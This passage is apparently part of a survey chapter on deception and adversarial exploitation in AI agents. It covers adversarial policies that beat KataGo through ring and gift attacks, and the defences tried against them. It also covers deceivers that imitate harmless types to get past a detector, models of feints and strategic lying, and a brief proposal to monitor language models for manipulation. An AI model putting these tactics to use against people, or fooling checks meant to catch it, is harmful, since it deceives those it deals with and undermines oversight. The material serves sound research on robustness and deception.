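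The study's most striking evidence comes from a game called Butterflies, in which the player earns points by catching butterflies and wins when none are left. Butterflies that reach a cocoon release more butterflies, so a player that quickly catches them all wins with a low score. IceLab, the highest-ranked program in the study, found the rational path in two of ten runs, while a simple greedy program that ranked 33rd found it in nine. The greedy program may have succeeded partly because it was too slow to win early.

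This reversal is weaker than it looks. Anderson and colleagues later ran a selection of the programs ten more times, and their table of results over twenty runs lists ten successes for the greedy program and nine for IceLab. The overall ranking does not favour simple programs either. Six programs that usually rank near the top of the competition finished between 2nd and 15th of 36, while basic search methods took four of the last five places. The results show that each program has its own weaknesses and that none does best on everything, but they do not show that sophisticated programs are easier to deceive in general.

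The theorem gives an ordinary user little reason to worry, because it covers vast numbers of problems that nobody will ever meet. It matters more when an opponent chooses the problem, because the opponent needs to find only one kind of position that the program handles badly, however well it does on average. Anderson and colleagues think they could build a game to defeat any program on their list. Those programs were research entries of modest ability, though, and a much stronger program might have no weakness that an opponent could exploit.

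### Training a bad player to beat a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo improves these judgements with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers measure the size of this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

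The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a randomly initialised network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of each game. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program that learns by self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, the researchers started with an early, weak version of KataGo. As the adversary improved, they moved on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

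The first adversary won through what looks like a technicality in the scoring. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained to use, stones left on the board at the end count even if they are hopelessly surrounded. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if the game were settled, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing when that could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

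Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different strategy. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of games against the original program with 4,096 visits. In six sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it beat the patched program playing without search by large margins, between 106.5 and 137.5 points.

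Yet amateurs beat this adversary, which had used about 14% as much computing power in training as KataGo and had learned very little about Go in general. Wang and colleagues treat its losses to amateurs as a sign that it was exploiting a weakness in KataGo. If it had beaten KataGo by playing better Go, it should also have beaten the people KataGo beats.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's stones join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a *cyclic group*. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills its remaining empty points.

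A human player can see that the ring is in danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's internal activity was similar for both until its 26th layer, where a few channels responded very differently. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. These findings don't explain the weakness, but KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. Self-play also provides little practice, because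 two copies of KataGo rarely build such rings against each other and may not exploit a mistake they share.

More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. When it examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games while using only 600 visits itself. Searching about 2,400 times as much had raised KataGo's share of wins from under 3% to 28%. This fits the claim about unlimited computation, since KataGo won more often with more search, but it also shows how little protection a practical amount of computation may give. Each line of the search ends in an evaluation by the same network, so the search repeats the network's mistake unless it reaches the capture itself.

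Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without help from a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the research team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against several top programs. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a participant mentions a report of success from a player ranked 5-kyu, an ordinary amateur grade.

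### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it began winning again.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences they developed. They wanted a program that would not lose through mistakes a human would avoid, and that an attacker could not beat without a large amount of computing power. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a *vision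 transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. If Wu's suggestion was right, this change might have removed the problem.

The table gives the win rates of ring-based attacks on these programs. Researchers trained or adapted each attacker for the network it attacked or for a close variant.

| Target | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before training on rings | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
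| KataGo, 2022, before training on rings | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
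| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rise from 47% to 65% does not mean that extra training made KataGo weaker, because the attackers differed and the later one had trained for longer. The defences made KataGo harder to attack, and they also seem to have made search more useful. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions. Wu then added that attacker's positions to the training, but Tseng and colleagues found another attack that won more than half its games against the next version.

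Tseng and colleagues found that any one fixed attack was easy to defend against. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat the attacker it had just trained against. The next attacker changed the size of the ring, its position or the stones inside it. To a human these are minor variations on one trick, but KataGo did not transfer what it had learned from one to the next. An attacker trained separately, with less than 5% of the target's computing power, won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds of training had given KataGo some protection.

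The transformer's failure is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks alone cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues estimate that their transformer played at a top human level with 32,768 visits, yet it still misjudged rings. They consider self-play training a likely cause, because a program that only plays its equal may never explore the positions that would reveal its mistake. They have not tested this directly, and they say a much deeper transformer might do better.

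They also found a "gift attack" that does not depend on rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, predicting that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position makes the recapture illegal, and the adversary rescues a group that had seemed lost. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but was less effective against deeper search. The repetition rule rarely affects the value of a move, so the network may have learned to ignore it, which would make the gift attack a generality trap much like the tenth piece of cheese.

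### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers so that the network could read local detail and connect distant parts of the board. They tested it on 24 games from Wang and colleagues. The attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% with a purely convolutional network to 24% with the mixed one. This is a large improvement, but the test used recorded games, and in the earlier studies defences against a fixed attack also looked successful until someone trained a new attacker.

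KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. Its release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training them in May 2026. By August, the Go analysis service AI Sensei was using KataGo's strongest transformer network and, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reported fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Neither source reports a test against ring attacks. The release notes also describe an optional feature, added in October 2025, that saves a good move KataGo had overlooked and applies it when the user returns to an earlier position. This helps someone analysing a game, but only after the search has found the move.

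In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. Before the match he said that humans simply could not beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting, a very different approach from the ring attack. His win is evidence of how large KataGo's ordinary advantage is, but it has little bearing on how KataGo would fare against an opponent trained to find its mistakes. The strongest published evidence on that still dates from 2022 to 2024.

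### What the attacker had to know

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, but could not inspect the numbers inside the network. Anyone can get this access, because KataGo is free to download. The adversary also needed a target that stayed the same. It played a huge number of games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from their defeats. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept updating while an attacker was learning might be harder to beat.

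The adversary did not need an exact model of its target. When planning its moves, it predicted KataGo's replies from the network alone, as if KataGo did no searching. These predictions were accurate enough for it to beat a version that searched ten million positions. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help. Without further training, it was far less effective against other Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who could adapt the idea to a new opponent, beat Leela Zero even when it used 100,000 visits.

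KataGo therefore had more computing power than its attacker both in training and during play. The adversary had an advantage because it used its computing power to study one opponent. Pelrine did not need to repeat that computation, since he could learn what it had found from the game records.

### Whether this is deception

Wang and colleagues say that their adversary tricks KataGo, and Anderson and colleagues call their games deceptive. Both descriptions are open to dispute, because exploiting a weakness isn't always deception. A boxer who keeps hitting an opponent's weak side isn't deceiving him, but he is if he feints with his left and hits with his right, because the feint makes the opponent expect the wrong punch.

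The ring attack partly resembles the feint. KataGo wrongly estimates that it is almost certain to win, so it neglects the ring. Training also favoured the adversary's moves because they have this effect. They are bad moves against an amateur and win only against a player that misjudges the ring. Unlike Shkolnikov's coin-tossing program, the attack therefore meets the requirement that something select the misleading behaviour for its effect on the target.

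KataGo's second move in its first game against Shin, by contrast, surprised him but did not deceive him. Son reports that the move was so unusual that it made a month of Shin's preparation useless, although Shin thought it might have been a small mistake. Shin lost, but KataGo had not trained against him, and nothing suggests that it chose the move for its effect on him.

The ring attack on KataGo seems to count as deception, even though the adversary hides nothing. The strongest objection is that every stone is in view, and a beginner who has heard about the trick can avoid it. Under the definition that Ward and colleagues use, an agent has no incentive to deceive another about a fact that the other already observes, which seems to rule out deception on an open board. But KataGo observes only the stones, and it has not worked out from their positions that the ring will die. If seeing a fact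 means being able to work it out, the definition covers the ring attack. This seems the better reading, because a false conclusion about visible stones can mislead a player as badly as a false report about hidden ones.

The video games are a more doubtful case of deception, and "trap" describes them better. Anderson and colleagues note that any intention belongs to the designer, not the game, and the designer gains nothing within the game when a program takes the wrong path. A greedy program that kills the hostages may have no belief about the enemies' value, because its search stopped before reaching them. It chose poorly, but it is hard to name a falsehood it accepted.

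## Opponents who reason one step further

The adversary that beat KataGo used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, while KataGo planned as though its opponent were a copy of itself. In many games an agent can gain an advantage by modelling its opponent more deeply than its opponent models it. A poker player may think about which cards her opponent holds, about which cards he thinks she holds, or about what he thinks she believes about his hand. *Depth of mentalising* is the number of levels of this kind that an agent can represent. A shallow reasoner cannot work out what a deeper one is doing, but as Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, show, it can sometimes notice that something is wrong and make itself costly to exploit. (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph.)

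### Beliefs about beliefs

Alon and colleagues number the levels of reasoning from −1. A level −1 agent reacts to what happens and treats other agents' actions as part of its surroundings. A level-0 agent assumes that its opponent is at level −1 and tries to infer the opponent's goals from its actions. A level-1 agent assumes that its opponent is at level 0, so it models the opponent's beliefs as well as its goals and can predict how its own actions will change those beliefs. A level-2 agent assumes a level-1 opponent, and so on.

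In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi turned this idea into a planning method. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. Such an agent gives each possible state a probability, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In an *interactive POMDP*, the unknown state includes the other agent's *type*, which consists of its beliefs and its fixed characteristics, such as its preferences. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent's type, one level further down.

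In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) treat a model of the target's mind as a precondition for planned deception. Without one, the deceiver could not know what the target would infer from a statement, so any resulting false belief would be an accident.

A level-0 agent has no model of anybody's beliefs, so it cannot represent a level-1 opponent, which has beliefs about the level-0 agent's beliefs. The same limit applies at higher levels. To represent a level-2 opponent, a level-1 agent would have to model someone who is modelling a level-1 agent. It would therefore have to model itself, including the model it is trying to build. Only a level-3 agent can represent a level-2 opponent, and a level-3 agent cannot represent a level-4 opponent.

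An agent with a deeper opponent therefore has a misspecified model. Bayes' rule will move its belief towards the shallow type that best fits the opponent's actions, and the opponent can choose its actions with this in mind. The judge in the courtroom did not have this problem, because the theory assumed that she knew the prosecutor's strategy. Economists often make this assumption by studying an *equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' and everyone predicts the others correctly.

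### A sender that pretends to be random

Alon and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a twelve-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

The receiver is a level-0 agent that knows of three kinds of level −1 sender. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers equally often. The other two are *threshold senders*, which try to keep as much of the money as they can. One needs to keep at least 10% and the other at least 50%. They start with low offers and raise them when the receiver refuses, so the receiver does best by refusing low offers until they improve. Refusing doesn't improve a random sender's offers, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets.

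This works well as long as the sender is one of the three, because its first few offers usually reveal which one. Alon and colleagues call even the receiver's strategic refusals deceptive. But a level −1 sender has no beliefs about the receiver that could be false, so "pressure" seems a better word.

A level-1 sender also wants to keep as much as it can, but it can simulate the receiver's reasoning and knows that the receiver accepts anything from a random sender. It therefore opens with a fairly high offer. Under Alon and colleagues' formula for choosing offers, a threshold sender opens by offering half the money only about 1.2% of the time, while a random sender does so 9.1% of the time. If the receiver initially considers all three types equally likely, that offer raises its belief that the sender is random from 33% to about 80%.

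The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Low offers are more typical of a threshold sender, so they are some evidence against the random type. But a random sender could make any sequence of offers, so no sequence can rule that type out. The level-1 sender can also calculate in advance how far each offer will shift the receiver's belief. In the simulations, the receiver still considered the random type most likely in all twelve rounds. A sender with a 10% threshold kept about 40% more than the receiver expected, and a sender with a 50% threshold kept about 70% more.

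The trick requires a harmless type of sender for the deceiver to imitate. A designer might include a random sender among the receiver's hypotheses so that the receiver can account for unexpected behaviour, but a deceiver can easily pass as a random sender because any behaviour is consistent with one.

### Detecting a deception without understanding it

Alon and colleagues' defence, the *ℵ-mechanism*, adds two checks to the receiver's ordinary reasoning. They introduce it with a comparison to a parasite that looks like an ant, which may get past a colony's guards but will give itself away if it eats and never works.

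One check concerns behaviour. For each type of sender it knows, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers that this type might have made so far. It compresses each sequence with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, which shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, the type fails the check. A supposedly random sender that offers a tenth every time will fail because its offers are too regular. (When a player's successive actions are independent of each other, the receiver can simply compare how often each action occurs with how often it should.)

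The other check compares the receiver's total reward so far with the totals from simulated games against each type. A setting determines how strict each check is. At 0.1, the real value must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated values, and at 0.3, between the 30th and 70th.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check in any round. If it has ruled out every type, it can conclude that it has no model of its opponent. It still doesn't know what the opponent wants or will do next, so it stops planning from its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the bargaining game, it refuses every further offer, a strategy called a *grim trigger*. This also hurts the receiver, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the punishment and has a reason to avoid it.

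Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the checks work, so the defence does not depend on secrecy. A deceiver that copied a random sender perfectly would pass the checks, but would also give the receiver as much as a random sender would. To profit, it must offer less, and its room for doing so shrinks over time. With the payoff check set to 0.1, an opening offer of a tenth passes. After twelve rounds, a receiver that has accepted every offer should have about 6 units from a random sender, and a total below about 4.6 fails.

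Alon and colleagues tested 25 combinations of settings. The level-1 senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and give away more. In one illustrated case, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

A smaller gap does not always leave the receiver better off. Without the defence, the receiver earned about 0.1 per round against either sender. Against the sender with the 10% threshold, the best settings doubled its earnings to 0.2 per round, but some settings cut them by more than half. The sender with the 50% threshold usually triggered the punishment early, after which neither side earned anything, and the receiver earned more than 0.1 per round only when both settings were at 0.1. Alon and colleagues count the result against this sender as successful deterrence because the sender's reward also fell sharply. The threat would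 be most useful if such a sender could decline to play, because the receiver would then not have to carry it out.

### A deceiver that meets a deeper opponent

In their second game, one player's gain is the other's loss. One of two payoff tables applies for all twelve rounds. In each round, the row player chooses top or bottom while the column player chooses left, middle or right. Each number in the table is the amount the column player pays the row player.

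| Table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Table 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which table applies, but the column player never does. Neither sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player has to infer the table from the row player's choices.

Suppose Table 1 applies and the row player knows it. A level −1 row player assumes that its opponent chooses at random, so it plays top, which yields 2 on average, while bottom yields only two-thirds. A level-0 column player recognises this pattern, plays middle and loses nothing. A level-1 row player instead opens with bottom, as if Table 2 applied. The column player believes that Table 2 applies and plays left, expecting to lose nothing, but loses 4. In the simulations, the average difference between the two players'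 rewards was 7 points.

A level-2 column player expects the trick and plays right, which earns it 2 whenever the row player chooses bottom. The level-1 row player cannot represent an opponent that expects the trick, so it attributes the unexpected choices to the small amount of randomness in every player's behaviour and continues to lose.

Alon and colleagues then gave the ℵ-mechanism to this would-be deceiver. The payoffs were hidden, so only the behaviour check could help, but it was enough to show that the column player was not at level 0. The row player switched to *minimax*, which means choosing the row whose worst payoff is highest. In Table 1 that row is top, which the level −1 player also chooses, so the row player defends itself against a deeper opponent by no longer bluffing. The column player's best reply is middle, and both players get zero. This defence costs much less than the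 grim trigger because the row player can guarantee itself zero without giving up money to punish anyone.

### The price of suspicion

The bargaining receiver's defence can also lose it money when nobody is trying to deceive it. With the payoff check set to 0.1, a genuinely random sender has about a 20% chance of failing it in any round, because 20% of the simulated totals lie outside the permitted range. At 0.3, the chance is 60%. A single failure is permanent, so the risk of a false alarm grows over twelve rounds. Alon and colleagues report that the probability of a false alarm was below 50% with both settings at 0.1 and close to 100% with strict settings. After a false alarm, the receiver refuses offers that would have averaged half the money.

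Even with loose settings, the defence lowered the receiver's average payoff against random senders from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. It raised the payoff against a deceiver with the 10% threshold by at most about 0.1. On these figures, the defence is worthwhile only if deceivers are at least as common as random senders, or if the threat keeps deceivers away altogether.

Other harmless opponents could set off an alarm if the receiver's expectations about a type are slightly wrong or the opponent makes a mistake. An unusually generous sender can fail the payoff check because the receiver's total is too high. Alon and colleagues found no settings that were best against all three senders they tested. They suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of confidence, so that a small anomaly would not cause total refusal.

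The ℵ-IPOMDP paper also compares an oversensitive detector to paranoia and conspiratorial thinking. Some earlier explanations attribute paranoia to too much mentalising, in which a person attributes overly elaborate intentions to others. In the ℵ-IPOMDP, however, a shallow reasoner can become suspicious just because it tolerates too little deviation from what it expects. It concludes that something is wrong but cannot identify what. The simulations involved no people, so the comparison is speculative, but they do show that excessive suspicion doesn't require deep reasoning.

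### Feints against a mixed population

In 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would attack Calais, then landed in Normandy. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) uses a simplified version of this story to explain how lies about intentions can succeed. An attacker sends a message that is free to send and names its destination, then attacks either Calais or Normandy while the defender chooses which to defend. If the defender chooses correctly, the attacker gains nothing. Otherwise, the attacker gains 1 at Normandy or *a* at Calais, where *a* is greater than 1 because Calais is easier to attack. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

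Because the two sides' interests are opposed, this cheap talk has no effect in an ordinary equilibrium. When *a* is 1.4, the attacker chooses Calais 42% of the time and gains 0.58 on average, the same as if it could not send messages.

Crawford adds players who follow simple rules. The simplest attacker tells the truth, and the simplest defender believes it. A more cunning attacker lies to exploit that belief, so a more cunning defender assumes the opposite of what it hears. An attacker who expects this can mislead the defender by telling the truth. However many steps are added, each simple attacker either lies or tells the truth, and each simple defender either believes the message or assumes the opposite. All the simple attackers go to Calais, where the gain is larger. Sophisticated players know how common each rule is and choose the best response, but they cannot tell which kind of opponent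 they face.

For example, suppose that 45% of defenders believe messages, 15% invert them and 40% are sophisticated. Among attackers, 60% lie, 20% tell the truth and 20% are sophisticated. A win is worth 1 at Normandy and 1.4 at Calais. A sophisticated attacker who announces Calais and lands in Normandy beats everyone except the inverters, for an average gain of 0.85. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais would beat only the believers, for an average gain of 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63. Crawford uses this to explain why the Allies did not feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the better target.

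A sophisticated defender who hears "Calais" knows that the attacker is equally likely to be truthful or sophisticated. If it defends Normandy, it loses 1.4 half the time, for an average loss of 0.7. If it defends Calais, it loses 1 half the time, for an average loss of 0.5. It therefore defends Calais and loses to a sophisticated attacker. This happens whenever the share of sophisticated attackers is less than *a* times the share of truthful ones, as long as the other conditions for the feint hold.

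The sophisticated defender makes the wrong choice without holding a false belief. Before the message, it put the chance of a Normandy landing at 20%, since only sophisticated attackers go there. After hearing "Calais", it raises this to 50%, which is closer to the truth, but it still defends Calais because a loss there would be worse. Like the judge, it understands the odds but cannot tell the cases apart. This fits Crawford's 2003 summary that rational players in such equilibria exploit simpler ones but "are not themselves fooled". Believers are deceived, and they lose an average of 1.04 across all attackers, compared with 0.2 for sophisticated defenders.

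When sophisticated players are common on both sides, they randomise in a way that cancels the gains from fooling simple players. Each player's average result is then the same as in the ordinary equilibrium, so a believer's average loss falls to 0.58. Simple players benefit because they are hard to distinguish from sophisticated ones.

A deceiver can also mislead a sceptical target with the truth. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Kongming waits in ambush along the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. His enemy Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick to drive him onto the main road. He therefore takes the Huarong Road and walks into the ambush. Sarkadi and colleagues allow for this in their model, in which a target that distrusts a speaker believes the opposite of what the speaker says.

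### Correct averages and false conclusions

A target can also make mistakes because its knowledge is too coarse. In Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* (2010), agents have correct but incomplete knowledge of how others behave. Their earlier working paper, *Towards a theory of deception*, explains that an agent knows only how other agents react on average across groups of situations. The agent then adopts the simplest theory that fits these averages and responds to that theory as well as it can.

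Suppose half of all advisers always tell the truth. The other half tell the truth four times about minor matters and then lie the fifth time, when the stakes are high. A client who knows only that dishonest advisers tell the truth 80% of the time may assume that they have an 80% chance of telling the truth each time. Each true statement then multiplies the client's odds that the adviser is honest by 1/0.8, so four true statements raise its belief that the adviser is honest from 50% to 71%. It therefore expects the fifth statement to be true with a probability of 94%. The correct probability is still 50%, because both kinds of adviser tell the truth the first four times.

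To avoid this mistake, the client needs to know when dishonest advisers lie as well as how often, but it does not need deeper recursive reasoning. Unlike a player that only counts past actions, the client uses them to infer what kind of adviser it faces. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this way of reasoning to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. The client takes early honesty as a sign of good character when the low stakes explain it just as well.

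People seem to reason in this way. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2019), some senders had an incentive to mislead the receivers. Telling the truth until the key period and then lying was much more common than it should have been, and senders who did this had higher expected payoffs. A model in which three-quarters of the participants reason coarsely fits the results well, which supports the theory but doesn't establish what each participant was thinking.

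### Does greater depth always win?

In the row-and-column simulations, the deeper player had the advantage in every pairing that Alon and colleagues tested without the defence, but it also had an accurate model of its opponent. Reasoning further can hurt a player whose model is wrong. Crawford's inverters reason one step further than believers, yet they lose to an attacker who tells the truth because they expect it to lie. Which of the two does better depends on the attacker, since an inverter never loses to a liar and a believer never loses to a truthful attacker.

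The agents in the ℵ-IPOMDP have a similar weakness. Each assumes that its opponent is exactly one level below it, so it may treat a much simpler opponent as an anomaly. Alon and colleagues suggest letting an agent consider every level below its own, which would fix this but take more computation. A target could also add levels of its own in response to a deeper opponent, but they warn that this could become an arms race that demands a lot of computation. Minimax avoids the arms race in the row-and-column game because its guarantee does not depend on how the opponent reasons.

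It is less clear how this applies to language models. Alon and colleagues argue that models able to reason about other minds might use this ability to manipulate people. They propose comparing a model's output with what one would expect in context, and blocking users who try to use the model for manipulation. They did not test this proposal, and checking a conversation would be harder than checking the bargaining game, which has only eleven possible offers and three known types of sender. Legitimate conversations vary far more, so false alarms could be a serious problem.

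Li and colleagues' 2025 persuasion games with language models provide only indirect evidence. Their search for better prompts resembles moving up one level of reasoning at a time, but an algorithm ran the search, so the results do not show how many levels a language model can handle on its own.

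## Misleading a player who predicts from past behaviour

Many players expect an opponent to keep behaving as it has so far, and never try to work out what it is thinking. A pool shark exploits this by losing on purpose, so that someone watching agrees to play him for money, and then playing well. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) models this trick mathematically and analyses how much it can earn and how hard it is to plan.

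### Counting what the opponent has done

In their model, two players repeat the same game for a fixed number of rounds. The deceiver's target is a *count-based learner*, whose choices depend only on how many times the deceiver has played each action, not on the order. The rule they study most is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. The learner adds up what each of its own actions would have earned against everything the deceiver has done so far, then plays the action with the highest total.

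Empirical risk minimization (ERM) works well if the deceiver draws each action at random from a fixed distribution. But the learner has no hypothesis in which the deceiver plans its moves, so its model is misspecified when the deceiver does plan.

Ahmadi and colleagues measure deception against a standard of honest play. They count play as non-deceptive if the player announces a fixed *mixed strategy*, a set of probabilities for choosing among its actions, and follows it in every round. The player announces probabilities rather than exact moves because revealing each move in advance would make it lose badly at many games. Economists call the most that a player can earn per round from an announced mixed strategy its *Stackelberg value*. The *deception bonus* is the total that the best sequence of actions earns against a particular learner, minus the total from the best announced strategy.

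### Fifty-one points from a simple alternation

In one of their games, the learner tries to match the deceiver's action and the deceiver tries to avoid a match. The learner also has a safe action, c. Each cell gives the deceiver's payoff and then the learner's. "Tiny" is a positive amount that adds up to less than one point over the whole game.

| Deceiver's action | Learner plays a | Learner plays b | Learner plays c |
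|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, tiny |
| b | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, tiny |

The deceiver gains nothing here by announcing its strategy. If the strategy makes a or b clearly more likely, the learner matches the more likely action and the deceiver loses on average. If it gives both the same probability, the learner takes the safe action and the deceiver gets zero.

Now suppose the deceiver plays b, a, b, a and so on without announcing it. The learner breaks ties in favour of the leftmost action.

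| Round | Learner's scores for a, b, c | Learner plays | Deceiver plays | Deceiver earns |
|---:|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | a | b | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, tiny | b | a | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, tiny | c | b | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, tiny | b | a | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, tiny | c | b | 0 |

The last two rows then repeat until the game ends. In 100 rounds, the deceiver earns a point in the first round and in each of the 50 even-numbered rounds, for a total of 51. No other sequence does better, because if the deceiver played the leading action again, it would lose a point that it could at best win back later.

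A person would probably spot the alternation within a few rounds, but the learner cannot because it does not record the order of the deceiver's actions. By the end, its estimate of how often the deceiver plays each action is almost exactly right, yet before every even round it predicts b and the deceiver plays a. Similarly, the client knew how often dishonest advisers lie but not when.

One of the 51 points does not come from deception. In the first round the learner has no expectations to manipulate, and the deceiver gains that point only by knowing how the learner breaks ties. The bonus includes any such gain from predicting a deterministic opponent, so it can overstate how much the deceiver gains from the learner's false beliefs.

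### Games with no bonus and games with a jackpot

The deceiver cannot gain anything if the learner has an action that is best whatever the deceiver does. In another of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the learner always earns 1 from its first action and 0 from its second. The deceiver would earn 10 if the learner chose the second action, but no history of play can make the learner prefer it, because the first action is better even if the learner predicts the deceiver's move wrongly.

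Some plans that look like hustling also earn the deceiver little more than it could get by announcing its strategy. In the game that Ahmadi and colleagues use to show the value of planning ahead, the deceiver can give up its payoff in every odd round to lure the learner into a choice that pays the deceiver 10 in every even round. This earns 500 points in 100 rounds, compared with 100 for taking the best immediate payoff each time. But the deceiver could also earn nearly 500 by announcing a strategy that mixes the same two actions almost equally.

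At the other extreme, the bonus has no upper limit. Suppose the deceiver in the matching game has a third action, c, which earns it 1,000 points at the learner's expense if the learner also plays c, and nothing otherwise. The best announced strategy still earns less than one point in total. But a deceiver that plays b and then a makes the learner's scores equal, so the learner chooses c in the third round and the deceiver plays c to gain the 1,000 points. The learner then avoids c, its safe action, for the rest of the game and loses a point in every remaining round. The deceiver finishes with 1,099 points.

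A learner that forgets earlier rounds does much worse. If it remembers only the last two, the deceiver can repeat b, a, c indefinitely and collect the jackpot 33 times in 100 rounds.

Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus against ERM in random games, with 500 trials per setting. In *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average bonus was substantial and rose with the number of actions. In *general-sum* games, where both players can gain or lose together, it was consistently low. They suggest that random general-sum games often contain outcomes that suit both players, which leaves less to gain from deception. However, the payoffs were independent random numbers, and real markets or negotiations have more structure.

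### When planning the deception is too hard

The deceiver's best sequence of actions is easy to find in the matching game, but in other games it can be very long. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a game in which the deceiver must bring several of the learner's scores back to exactly zero before the learner will play the only action that rewards the deceiver. Each of the deceiver's actions shifts these scores by a different prime number. With the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the shortest successful plan takes 12,901 rounds.

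They also prove that finding the best sequence against ERM is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is a statement such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the game, the deceiver has two actions for each variable, one to set it true and one to set it false. It also has an action called Done, which yields an enormous payoff if the learner plays Done in the same round.

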